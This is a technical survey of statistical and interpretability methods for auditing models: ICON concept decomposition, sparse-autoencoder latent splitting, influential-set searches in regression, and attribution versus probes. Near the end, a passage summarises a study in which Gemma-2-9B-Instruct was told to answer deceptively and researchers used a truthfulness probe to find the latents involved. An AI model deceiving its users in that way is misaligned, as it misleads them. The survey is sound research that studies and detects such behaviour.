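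Even when two components are perfectly correlated, an auditor who has the network's weights can calculate the effect of ablating either one without refitting the rest. A 1988 experiment by Mozer and Smolensky, recounted by Vadera and Ameen, shows the advantage of this. They scored the parts of small networks with a derivative much like an attribution score with a zero reference. One network had four inputs whose correlation with the target ranged from perfect to zero. Inputs more correlated with the target had larger learned weights, but only the perfectly correlated input had a high score.

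The uncertainty returns when auditors have to estimate a contribution from data, as they do when they look for human-readable concepts in activations.

### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a concept direction that researchers usually get from a linear probe. They use the gradient to check whether moving the activations along the vector raises or lowers an output, such as the score for a diagnosis. They usually report the share of examples for which the output rises, so 0.5 means no consistent effect. The test is meant to exclude concepts that a probe can detect but the model does not use.

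The test is unreliable when concepts are correlated. Suppose a layer represents beards by shifting its activations by a vector u, but does not represent neckties. In the researcher's images, 90% of people with neckties have beards, compared with 10% of people without. The average activations of the two groups then differ by (0.9 − 0.1)u = 0.8u. The necktie CAV calculated from this difference points in the same direction as the beard CAV, so both concepts get the same score.

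Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, describe a real case of collinearity. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, the vectors for beards and neckties were nearly parallel, and steering an image generator towards neckties also added moustaches. Rane and colleagues argue that analysing one concept at a time is a basic flaw of both probes and CAVs.

### ICON

The ICON method analyses all the concepts together using partial least squares. The explanatory variables are the concept labels and the model's target, such as a diagnosis, and the outcomes are a layer's activations. Partial least squares finds the weighted sum of labels and the weighted sum of activations that have the largest covariance, subtracts them from the data, and repeats the search on what is left.

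ICON then divides the variance of each activation sum among the labels. It adds the labels to a regression in descending order of weight and assigns each label the extra variance it explains. This gives each concept a share of the layer's variance and leaves an unexplained share.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on 90 small networks trained on simulated images. They created 100 concepts, of which 15 affected the images. The other 85 had a true importance of zero, but 60 of them were correlated with one of the 15. Each method received 30 of the concepts and 500 images. The error in the table is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement.

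| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

Marginal R² is the variance a concept explains by itself, and partial R² is the extra variance it explains once all the other concepts are accounted for. The other baselines were regression coefficients, Shapley values, linear probes and two kinds of CAV. The comparison is somewhat unfair to probes and CAVs because their scores are not meant to be shares of variance.

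Partial R² does slightly better than ICON at the output because the output is a single number, which ordinary multiple regression handles well. An auditor who studies one output, such as the log-probability of a refusal, may therefore not need ICON. In the last hidden layer, however, partial R² needed about 5,000 images to match the accuracy ICON reached with roughly 250.

The methods differed most clearly in false positives. As the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance linear probes assigned to the irrelevant concept grew by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON. Partial R² did not grow with the correlation either, but even at zero correlation it assigned irrelevant concepts three to seven times as much importance as ICON did.

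In another test, Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without microscope-lens artefacts, so it could not have learned the artefact as a shortcut. They then inserted the artefact into test images of melanoma, varying its correlation with the diagnosis from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON assigned the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers at every correlation. The linear probe's estimate rose with the correlation to as much as 12%, and both CAV scores stayed high.

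ICON also assigned importance to the artefact when the shortcut was real. Across ten classifiers trained with increasing exposure to the artefact, the artefact's importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. These percentages are shares of what the supplied concepts and diagnoses explain, and in the hidden layers they left at least about 80% of the variance unexplained.

A model that predicts age from brain scans was harder to check. The linear probe ranked employment status as the most important concept after age, while ICON gave it almost no importance. Rane and colleagues wanted to test the model on people whose employment status was unrelated to their age, but they could not assemble such a group because the youngest participants included no retired people. In a second test, they adjusted statistically for age and the other leading concepts and found no significant dependence on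 employment status.

### Who gets the shared variance

ICON's weak point is the rule that gives shared variance to the strongest contributor. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is a convention, because the data do not determine the right division. If an activation is the sum of two standardised concepts with a correlation of 0.9, both matter equally, but the methods report very different shares.

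| Method | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal R² | 95% | 95% | 190% |
| Partial R² | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| In order, concept 1 first | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| In order, concept 2 first | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| Shapley (average of both orders) | 50% | 50% | 100% |

ICON would produce one of the two 95–5 splits, and small random differences in the sample would determine which. The rule suits a screening test meant to avoid false alarms, but it can hide a concept that the model does use. The risk is greatest for a shortcut that closely tracks the correct answer, because the answer is also one of the variables that can receive the credit.

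The simulation does not test this case because the 15 concepts that affect the images were not correlated with one another. Rane and colleagues generated each concept independently of the others.

Ridge regression pulls the coefficients of correlated variables towards each other. The lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero, tends to keep an arbitrary variable from a correlated group, as Soale and Lukman note.

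The better solution is to collect data in which the concepts are not correlated. Rane and colleagues did this for a model that predicts binge drinking from brain scans, after ICON gave most of the credit to sex. When they retrained the model on a sample in which drinking was unrelated to sex, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, where chance is 50%. Auditors of language models can often separate concepts more easily, by writing violent prompts without profanity and profane prompts without violence. Even then, a concept's share of the variance in a layer does not show that changing the concept would change the model's behaviour.

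### Split and absorbed latents

Sparse autoencoders can add a similar problem. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives examples. In feature splitting, a dictionary has separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Larger dictionaries split features more. In feature absorption, a latent for female names fires on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because another latent specialises in "Lily". The training penalty encourages this, since one active latent incurs a smaller penalty than two.

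*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as replacing a broad latent with narrower ones that hardly overlap and together cover the same inputs. If the activations have the same scale, the broad latent equals the sum of its parts, and an auditor who puts them all into one regression gets exact collinearity and an infinite VIF.

If the dictionary contains only the parts, the VIF stays low. The parts never fire together, so their activations are almost uncorrelated even if they all have the same direction. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or always fire together and have perpendicular directions.

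Splitting can remove a harmful concept from an auditor's list. Suppose a single latent has an average attribution score of 1 over a set of prompts, using a zero reference. If the dictionary splits it into four equal parts, each part fires on a quarter of the prompts and averages 0.25. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep the single latent but discard all four parts. The effects of these parts add up, unlike those of masked components, so the auditor can recover the full score by summing over the group.

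Absorption is harder to correct. Suppose a deception latent does not fire on prompts about financial fraud because a fraud latent has absorbed that case. With a zero reference, the deception latent scores zero on those prompts, and the auditor might conclude that deception plays no part in them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that splitting carries a related risk, since the missing general category may be the one that matters for the model's behaviour.

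A dictionary can also contain many latents for something unimportant. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an SAE with 593 latents for a direction that had no measurable function after the first token position. A version of the SAE trained to preserve the model's outputs had two latents for that direction.

To group latents for an audit, it makes sense to compare what happens to the output when each is removed. Suvorikova and colleagues define a causal similarity for this purpose, and show that if the output responds linearly,

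causal similarity = activation similarity × cosine between the directions' effects on the output

Two perpendicular directions that raise the same output by the same amount have a cosine of 1 in this formula, so comparing the directions alone would miss their shared effect. But two parts of a split latent that never fire together have a causal similarity of zero, even if they do the same thing on different prompts. To find them, the auditor would also need to compare directions.

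Matching latents one to one between dictionaries does not work well either. If a latent splits into four equal parts, its activation similarity with each part is only 0.5. Suvorikova and colleagues instead distribute each latent's activation among all its counterparts in the other dictionary. This recovers the correct shares for both splitting and absorption in their idealised models. In a full dictionary, however, every latent competes for the same counterparts, and the shares are harder to interpret.

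Changes to training may reduce the problem. *C2R* (2026) adds a penalty for spreading one feature over several latents. Shi and colleagues report evidence that training with too few active latents per token produces latents that mix correlated features. If violence and profanity share one latent, ablating it cannot show which of them the model responds to. An auditor could repeat the analysis with dictionaries of different sizes and score groups of related latents together, though this is untested for harmful behaviour.

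## Influential sets and how to search for them

Analysts can expose masked observations, collinear variables and split latents by removing them in groups, but they rarely know which group to remove. In regression, the most influential set of size k is the group of k observations that changes a chosen result the most when all k are deleted and the model is refit. The result is often a single coefficient, and analysts usually care about change in one direction. For example, they may want to know whether deleting a few observations can turn a positive effect negative.

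Testing every set is rarely feasible. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) calculate in *Finding Most Influential Sets* that, at a microsecond per set, testing every set of 10 observations out of 100 would take about 200 days, and every set of 11 about 4.5 years. A language model takes far longer than a microsecond to run, but even at that speed, testing all two trillion pairs among two million SAE latents would take 23 days, and every group of three about 42,000 years.

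### Fifteen households out of 16,561

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, looked for small influential sets in trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households). In the largest trial, which covered 16,561 households in Mexico, the estimated effect on business profit was negative but not statistically significant. Removing one household makes the estimate positive, and removing 15, less than 0.1% of the sample, makes it positive and statistically significant. The smallest trial, in Mongolia, was among the most robust to a change of sign, since changing it required removing 2% of the sample.

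The change of sign is unsurprising because the Mexican estimate was already hard to distinguish from zero. The significant result is more striking, but an ordinary significance test overstates the evidence for it because the researchers chose the 15 households for their effect on the estimate.

Every dataset has a most influential set, so the analyst also needs to know how much influence to expect by chance. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) developed a test for this in *Testing Most Influential Sets*. They set the suspect observations aside, divide the rest into blocks and find the most influential set in each block. They then fit a distribution to these maxima and use it to calculate the probability of a maximum at least as large as the influence of the suspect observations. If the data have heavy tails and the set has a fixed size, even very large influence can arise by chance.

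### Additive, greedy and exact searches

A dataset of fourteen points shows how the search methods differ. It has ten ordinary points, five at (1, −1) and five at (−1, 1), three outliers at (10, 10), and one stray point at (1, 9). The fitted line through the origin has a slope of 299/311, or about 0.961. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether deleting three points can make the slope negative.

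For a line through the origin, the exact effect of deleting a set A is

b − b₍A₎ = Σ xᵢrᵢ (over points in A) / Σ xⱼ² (over points not in A)

The numerator is a sum over the deleted points, but the denominator shrinks as the set grows, so the effect of deleting the points together isn't the sum of their separate effects.

Additive methods ignore this. Broderick, Giordano and Meager's method calculates every point's derivative score, xᵢrᵢ/Σxₖ², and adds up the k largest. Here the stray point scores 0.026, each outlier scores 0.012 and the ordinary points have negative scores. The method therefore selects the stray point and two outliers, and predicts a slope of 0.911 after their removal. A second additive method, which uses the exact effect of each single deletion, selects the same three points and predicts 0.899. The actual slope without them is 0.818.

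The greedy method deletes the point with the largest single effect, refits the line, recalculates all the effects and repeats. It first deletes the stray point, which lowers the slope to 0.935, and then two of the three outliers, which lower it to 0.905 and 0.818. This is the same set as before, and it is the wrong one, because deleting all three outliers instead gives a slope of −0.091. Since the method can't restore a deleted point, it would find the reversal only with a fourth deletion, which brings the slope to −1.

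Konrad and Kuschnig's 2026 method does find the best three. It uses a procedure for maximising ratios that Werner Dinkelbach published in 1967:

1. Start with a guess, η, for the largest achievable change in the slope. Zero will do.
2. Give each point the score xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ², and select the k highest.
3. Calculate the exact change from deleting those points, and use it as the new η.
4. Repeat until the selected set stays the same.

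The term ηxᵢ² raises a point's score to account for how much removing it shrinks the denominator. With η = 0, the method selects the stray point and two outliers, and removing them changes the slope by 0.143. With η = 0.143, each outlier scores 18.2 and the stray point scores 8.2, so the method selects the three outliers, and removing them changes the slope by 1.052. The next round selects the same three points, so the search ends. Each round takes time proportional to the number of observations.

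The guarantee covers one coefficient. If the regression has other variables, the method first subtracts the parts of x and y that those variables predict, and keeps these adjustments fixed during the search. Refitting the full regression would recalculate them and could give a different most influential set.

### Methods that bound the answer

An analyst can also ask for the smallest number of observations whose removal brings a coefficient to zero. In *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) make this problem easier by allowing the removal of fractions of observations. For the fourteen points, the slope is zero when the weighted sum of xᵢyᵢ is zero. The full sum is 299 and each outlier contributes 100, so the analyst must remove at least 2.99 points' worth of weight. This is a lower bound on the number of whole points, so removing two cannot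 be enough. Deleting the three outliers reverses the sign of the slope, so the minimum is three.

With several coefficients, the condition also depends on the values the other coefficients would take after the deletion. Moitra and Rohatgi's algorithm, NetApprox, tries a finite grid of these values and, for each one, solves a linear program, a standard optimisation problem, to find the smallest removal. The number of linear programs grows roughly as P^(P/2), where P is the number of coefficients, so the method suits regressions with few coefficients. Daniel Freund and Samuel Hopkins instead used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. They recommend a "warm start", in which Gurobi first solves the version with fractional weights and then uses that solution to search for whole observations to remove.

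These algorithms produce upper bounds on the size of the smallest set that would change the conclusion. Others produce lower bounds, which can guarantee that no smaller set would change it but don't identify the set that would. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) point out in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* that an analyst can also ask how few training examples must be removed before a prediction crosses a decision boundary. For a linear probe, that number would measure how securely the training sentences support a particular label.

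### Which methods find the reversal

Huang and colleagues compared seven methods on datasets where deleting at most 1% of the observations reverses the sign of a coefficient. They deleted the points that each method suggested and refitted the model. A method failed if the sign stayed the same or if it suggested deleting more than 1% of the observations. False alarms matter little in this comparison because they can be detected with a single refit.

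Three of the datasets were synthetic. One contained the single extreme outlier on which the derivative score fails. Another combined the 1,000 ordinary points with the distant cluster of ten that mask one another. Both additive methods selected eight of the cluster points and two ordinary ones, which left a slope of 0.28 instead of −0.99.

The remaining synthetic dataset was ill-conditioned because its 1,000 ordinary points had almost the same x-value and so contained little information about the slope. Another ten points lay to their left. Deleting those ten changes the slope from 7.40 to −1.04, but the additive methods reduced it only to 5.38. The slope of −1.04 has a standard error of about 1, so it is weak evidence that the true slope is negative.

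The real datasets were:

- **Gene expression.** In 65,539 measurements from the mouse visual cortex, deleting 172 changes the slope relating two genes from 0.536 to −0.003. The additive methods deleted 656 and still left a slope of 0.355.
- **House prices.** In a sample of 340 homes in Ames, Iowa, deleting three changes the slope of price on pool area from 208 to −7 dollars per square foot. The additive methods left it at 40.
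- **Sparrows.** In a sample of about 130 birds, deleting one changes the coefficient for head length from −0.69 to 0.40. The additive methods found this bird, but NetApprox selected a different one and both versions of Gurobi deleted four.

The table also gives running times on a simulated dataset of 75,000 observations and 50 variables.

| Method | Datasets on which it failed | Running time |
|---|---|---|
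| Sum of derivative scores | One outlier, two populations, ill-conditioned, genes, houses | 0.03 s |
| Sum of exact single deletions | Two populations, ill-conditioned, genes, houses | 0.05 s |
| Greedy, with derivative scores | One outlier | 63 s |
| Greedy, with exact deletions | None | 76 s |
| NetApprox | Sparrows | 60 min |
| Gurobi | One outlier, two populations, ill-conditioned, genes, sparrows | 4 min |
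| Gurobi with warm start | Genes, sparrows | Over an hour with only 10 variables |

Huang and colleagues recommend using the greedy method with exact deletions and plotting the data, which is sound advice for regressions of this size. The additive methods are still useful on much larger problems, where one refit is enough to confirm any reversal they find. All methods succeeded on two further datasets, one of rainforest shrubs and one of woody plants.

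But the greedy method has no general guarantee. Huang and colleagues made it fail on a dataset with 1,000 points at x = 0 and ten packed tightly at x = −1. The ten points determine the slope, but each has a tiny residual and a leverage of at most about a tenth, so deleting any one of them changes very little. Deleting a single point at x = 0 can have a larger effect, so the greedy method deletes points there instead. NetApprox found the cluster. Huang and colleagues could not find a realistic dataset on which the greedy method fails when it uses exact deletions.

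### Amplification and cancellation

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, distinguish two ways in which single effects fail to add up. In amplification, deleting a set has a much larger effect than the sum of the single deletions. If a dataset contains c identical copies of a point, each with leverage h, deleting all of them has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of deleting one. As h approaches its maximum of 1/c, this ratio grows without limit. It is 22 for the twin outliers.

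Cancellation occurs when deleting two points has less effect than deleting one of them. Suppose an analyst fits a line with an intercept to (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), a low point at (2, −5) and a high point at (8, 8). The slope is 1.17. Deleting the high point lowers it to −0.38, and deleting the low point lowers it to 1.07. No other single deletion lowers the slope, so an additive method that may delete two points chooses these two. Deleting both makes the slope exactly 0, so the analyst misses the change of sign that deleting the high point alone produces.

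Removing the high point reverses the low point's effect on the slope because it shifts the average x-value. With the high point included, the average is 2.67 and the low point lies to the left of it, where a low outcome raises the slope. Without the high point, the average is 1.6 and the low point lies to the right of it, where a low outcome lowers the slope.

Hu and colleagues proved that amplification and cancellation can each make a ranking by exact single deletions fail, even in ordinary linear regression. They also proved that recalculating the scores after each deletion solves the cancellation problem for pairs if the most influential single point belongs to the most influential pair. Under amplification this condition can fail, as it does with the stray point above. They constructed the outcomes and chose a convenient target prediction for their proofs, so the results show that failures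 are possible but not how common they are.

For some search problems, a greedy method is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible result. This guarantee requires submodularity, meaning that each addition contributes less as the set grows, whereas amplification makes later additions contribute more. Hu and colleagues showed that a second-order approximation to the deletion effect is generally not submodular, and they consider the exact effect unlikely to be.

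They tested a linear regression on the strength of concrete, a logistic regression on simulated waveforms and a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. In all three, recalculating the scores still found sets that were more influential on average than those found by ranking once, at every set size they tried. Refitting a neural network can produce different models, so they trained five with different random seeds and averaged the results.

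### Searching among a network's components

An auditor can use a similar greedy search on components. They ablate the component with the largest effect on the harmful behaviour, leave it ablated, recalculate every other component's score and repeat. With attribution scores, each round takes one forward and one backward pass per reply. For the 70 replies in OpenAI's health case, 100 rounds would take 7,000 forward and 7,000 backward passes.

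Suppose a harmful output equals min(1, a + b), with a = 1 and b = 0.5. Ablating a lowers the output to 0.5, while ablating b changes nothing. Once a is gone, ablating b lowers the output from 0.5 to 0, so a search that removes one component per round finds b in the second round. The first round would have to use actual ablations, because both gradients start at zero. If a and b are both 1, ablating either one alone changes nothing, so even ablations can't guide the first round. Deleting any single outlier from a cluster at (10, 10) has at least some effect on a regression, but ablating a redundant component can have none.

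An increase in a component's effect after an earlier ablation is useful evidence. Gong and colleagues ranked attention heads by this increase to find the backup name movers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports a related result in the models with two core neurons. Slightly weakening both neurons produced a larger response in the downstream components than the sum of their responses to weakening each one alone. When only one neuron is weakened, the other still carries part of the signal.

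Once the auditor has a candidate group, the next step is to ablate the whole group and compare the effect with that of ablating other groups. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, did this for SAE latents in the open model Gemma-2-2B. In one task, each prompt assigns arbitrary label words to sets of trigger words, and the model has to give the right label for a new list. The researchers selected nine latents that were active on nearly all such prompts and ablated them together at the final token. On prompts that the model had answered correctly before the ablation, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%.

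As controls, they ablated 20 random groups of nine other latents with similar activation frequency and strength. Accuracy after these ablations averaged 93.6%, so the damage wasn't simply the result of removing nine active latents. Ablating the chosen group did more damage than the average control in all twelve combinations of four tasks and three types of SAE, although the gap was sometimes small. In the weakest case, accuracy was 95.7% after ablating the chosen group and 98.3% after ablating the controls.

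This is strong evidence that the nine latents matter as a group but, as Hoang and colleagues say, it doesn't show that each one is necessary. The tasks were also harmless, so the same test still needs to be done on latents behind a harmful behaviour.

The comparison is fair because the researchers chose the latents for being active, not for their effect on accuracy. If an auditor instead searches many groups for the most damaging one, that group will look worse than random groups partly by chance. One remedy is to search on half of the prompts and measure the effects of the chosen and random groups on the other half.

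### Cross-terms

Correcting each component's attribution score separately cannot predict the effect of a group. If an auditor changes two activations by δ₁ and δ₂, the second-order estimate of the joint effect is

g₁·δ₁ + g₂·δ₂ + ½δ₁′H₁₁δ₁ + ½δ₂′H₂₂δ₂ + δ₁′H₁₂δ₂

The corrections for single components give the terms with H₁₁ and H₂₂. The last term, the cross-term, measures how changing one component alters the gradient of the other.

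In some cases the cross-term accounts for the whole error in adding individual effects. Suppose the output is the product ab, with both activations equal to 1. Ablating either one to zero lowers the output by 1, as its gradient predicts, so both reliability scores are 0. Adding the two effects predicts a change of −2, but ablating both activations changes the output by only −1. Including the cross-term, (−1) × (−1) = 1, gives the correct change of −1.

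*When Attribution Patching Lies* leaves these terms out because it aims to rank individual components. It estimates that measuring them for n components would take on the order of n² Hessian-vector products. For one chosen group, an auditor can get the combined second-order term from a single product by applying the Hessian to all the group's changes at once. Ablating the group jointly takes even less computation and includes the higher-order terms, so the second-order calculation is mainly useful for suggesting which groups to ablate.

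Sums of influence scores for training examples have a similar limitation. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out that a group's total can be near zero because every example has a weak effect or because strong effects cancel. They divide the group into clusters of examples with similar estimated effects on the weights, then adjust each cluster's contribution using the curvature of the deleted examples' losses and the cross-terms between clusters. This predicted the effect of removing groups better than the plain sum did on a logistic regression, a small neural network and an image classifier. They judged the predictions against a form of retraining that keeps the model close to its original weights and outputs, so the results may not hold for retraining from scratch.

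### Guarantees that apply only to regression

The greedy search and the bounds carry over exactly to the training sentences of a least-squares probe, as the single-deletion formulas do.

Using the greedy search on a network's components is supported by analogy and by some experiments, mainly on attention heads in GPT-2 small. Konrad and Kuschnig's exact search does not apply to components, because it requires the effect of a deletion to be a ratio of two sums, and the effect of a joint ablation generally cannot be written that way. Starting the greedy search from several different components might reduce the risk of a bad first choice, though nobody has tested this on a harmful behaviour.

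A positive finding is as easy to check in a network as in a regression. If ablating a group of components stops the harmful behaviour on the test prompts, and ablating matched random groups does not, the auditor has shown that the group matters on those prompts, however the search found it. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. In the fourteen-point dataset, the bound of 2.99 rules out every pair of points without testing any of them, but auditors have no comparable bound for the components of a large language model.

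## From an influential component to a harmful one

When ablating a group of latents stops a harmful behaviour, an auditor may conclude that the latents are harmful and that the developers should remove them. That conclusion rests on four claims: the latents are associated with the behaviour, changing the latents changes the behaviour, they do more harm than good, and removing them is the best response. Each claim needs its own evidence. A latent can be active whenever a model writes malicious code yet have no effect on the code. Another can affect the code only because it handles Python syntax. Even a latent that helps make the code malicious may also support a useful capability.

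### What a flag means in regression

Statisticians inspect a flagged observation rather than automatically deleting it. The University of Virginia Library gives two possible explanations for the same influential point. Someone may have dropped a zero when typing the outcome, which calls for a correction. Or the record may be correct and medication lowered that person's outcome, which may call for a different model. The library also recommends reporting the results with and without highly influential points.

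The usual cut-offs are rules of thumb.

| Measure | Cut-off | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 2p/n | Twice the average leverage |
| DFBETAS (absolute value) | 2/√n | Shrinks with n as fast as a typical observation's influence |
| Cook's distance | 4/n | Approximate value at average leverage with a studentized residual of 2 |

In a large sample, an observation's DFBETAS for a slope is roughly its standardised x-value times its standardised residual, divided by √n. The cut-off of 2/√n, which is 0.20 for 100 observations and 0.063 for 1,000, therefore flags observations for which that product exceeds 2. A studentized residual of 2 and a leverage of p/n give a Cook's distance of about (4/p) × (p/n) = 4/n.

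These rules flag some observations even when nothing is wrong. In the University of Virginia Library's simulations of clean data, the DFBETAS cut-off flagged about 6.5% of observations at every sample size. The leverage cut-off flags about 8% of a large sample with one normally distributed explanatory variable, and about 2% with ten. A fixed threshold, which flags fewer observations as the sample grows, is better for an analyst who cares about the absolute size of an effect.

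The cut-offs apply directly to the training sentences of a least-squares probe but have no counterpart for a network's components because, unlike leverages, attribution scores do not add up to a known total. An auditor therefore has to learn what an ordinary score looks like by scoring components unrelated to the behaviour.

### Two million tests

A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 20,000 of two million harmless latents. If 100 other latents caused the behaviour and the test caught every one, only about one flagged latent in 200 would be a real cause.

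The Bonferroni correction, the simplest option, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With two million latents, keeping the chance of even one false alarm below 5% means flagging only latents with a p-value below 0.000000025, or an effect about 5.6 standard errors from zero. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged latents. It sorts the m p-values and flags the k smallest, where k is the largest number for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m and q is the tolerated share. With q = 10%, flagging 100 of the two million latents requires the 100th p-value to be at most 0.000005. The standard guarantee applies when the tests are independent or positively dependent in a particular way.

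Splitting the prompts, as in a search for influential groups, also makes the correction for multiple tests less strict. If the first half is used to pick 100 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold for testing them on the second half is 0.0005.

But these corrections protect only against chance findings. A latent for medical vocabulary may have a real effect on a harmful medical reply, and with enough data it would pass any significance test.

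### Association and intervention

Researchers often look for latents whose activations rise and fall with a behaviour, and then steer or ablate the ones they find. Templeton and colleagues give an example, which they call somewhat cherry-picked, of how a latent's activation can differ from its effect on the output. When they asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution scores.

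*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) shows that activations and outputs on natural prompts are not always enough to determine which latent affects the output. Suppose two latents always have equal activations on these prompts, and the output equals the activation of the second. Regressing the output on the first latent gives a slope of 1, although changing that latent alone does nothing. If the output instead equalled the activation of the first latent, changing that latent would change the output by the same amount. The activations and outputs on natural prompts would be identical in both cases, so no statistic calculated from them can distinguish the two networks.

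This is perfect collinearity. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary across the prompts, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. Their evaluation groups had at most eleven prompts each, so the observed differences covered at most ten directions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside them. More prompts would cover more directions. Access to the weights avoids the problem, as it does for other collinear components, in this case by making the gradient available.

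Guo and colleagues also compared the gradient with a linear probe, here a regression of the output on a latent's activation at the final token. They multiplied the probe's slope by the average size of the edit to predict the effect of an intervention. The gap between this prediction and the attribution score is exactly

Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

| Part of the gap | Source | Example |
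|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | The slope across prompts differs from the average gradient | The output is x², and x is 0, 0 and 3 on three prompts. The slope is 3 and the average gradient is 2. |
| Omitted-variable term | Other activations move with the latent on natural prompts but not during the intervention | In the network with two equal latents, the slope for the first is 1 and its effect is 0. |
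| Edit–gradient covariance | Ablation makes larger edits on prompts where the model is more sensitive | A latent's activation is 10 on one prompt in ten, where the gradient is 0.5, and both are 0 elsewhere. Ablation to zero has an average effect of −0.5, but multiplying the averages gives −0.05. |

The omitted-variable term has the same form as the bias from leaving a relevant variable out of a classical regression. The two are identical if the output is linear in the activations. Otherwise, the average gradient replaces the omitted variable's coefficient. The covariance is zero when steering changes the activations by a fixed amount.

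The experiments covered GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming capitals, adding numbers and finding antonyms. The researchers selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. For a typical selected latent, the attribution score was only 3% to 5% of the probe's slope. Attribution almost exactly matched the effect of small steering steps, but for most latents it no longer matched the effect of steering at five times their maximum activation.

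When ablating a single latent changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no effect for about a third of the selected latents, even though their attribution was not negligible. Nearly all of these latents were never active at the final token, the only one the probe read.

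Ablating a group of up to ten latents selected by attribution also had a larger effect on held-out prompts than ablating the same number selected by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes, for every combination of model and task. Attribution outperformed FDFI, an importance measure designed to handle dependent variables, in three of the four models. The researchers specified this comparison after seeing their main results but before running it.

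This is strong evidence for using gradients to predict what an intervention will do. However, the study was limited to one layer of each model, 23 selected latents for Llama, and harmless tasks with short answers. A correct prediction for a single latent also does not rule out masking.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026), also from October 2026, found much weaker results. It scored SAE latents in GPT-2 small on movie reviews, comparing SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, with two gradient methods. One multiplies the gradient by the distance from a reference, as the attribution score does, and the other averages the gradient along the path to the reference.

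The three methods agreed moderately to strongly, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed then steered with each of 116 latents and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". The scores correlated only weakly with the size of these changes (0.20 to 0.28), and their correlations with the direction of the changes were not reliably different from zero. Agreement between the methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is accurate.

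Most of the conflict with Guo and colleagues probably comes from what the scores were computed from. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a separate probe to classify the reviews from the latents, and their gradients describe that probe, but they measured effects in GPT-2's own output. They did this deliberately, to see whether explanations of a probe carry over to the model. The poor match between gradients and effects fits the finding that a probe's slope is a bad guide to interventions, but it is not a direct test of gradients taken through the model.

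Averaging may also have weakened the results. For a linear probe, all three methods score a latent as its weight times the difference between its average activation in 2,000 evaluation reviews and its average in 100 background reviews. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the sign of that difference is largely due to chance. The weights alone correlated at 0.41 with the direction of the steering effects, while the full scores correlated at −0.05.

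Despite these differences, one of Xie and Al-Moubayed's results is relevant to audits. They edited sentences so that they knew what caused the change in sentiment. The scores identified the affected latents fairly well when an emotional clause was added (0.79, where 0.5 is chance), but barely better than chance when an emotional word was deleted (0.52). An auditor could likewise miss a behaviour that arises because a protective latent has become less active.

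A month earlier, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues had studied a probe for truthfulness in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. They then ranked 16,384 latents by how closely each latent's direction aligned with the probe, and separately by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 in each ranking had only 12 latents in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

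| How the researchers chose 16 latents | Answers changed by ablation | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's reading, including activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Ranking latents by gradient did badly here, although the gradient came from the model itself. However, the ranking used only the gradient's average size, without the activation that an attribution score also includes. It also ignored sign, so the effects of highly ranked latents could cancel when the researchers removed them together.

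The probe did better once the researchers took activation into account. Removing its whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the probe had detected something the model used. Sixteen well-chosen latents had almost the same effect. An association can lead to a cause, but an intervention has to confirm it. Researchers should also measure the intervention's effect on the model's behaviour directly, because the latents most aligned with the probe moved its reading three times as much as the shared latents did but changed only half as many answers.

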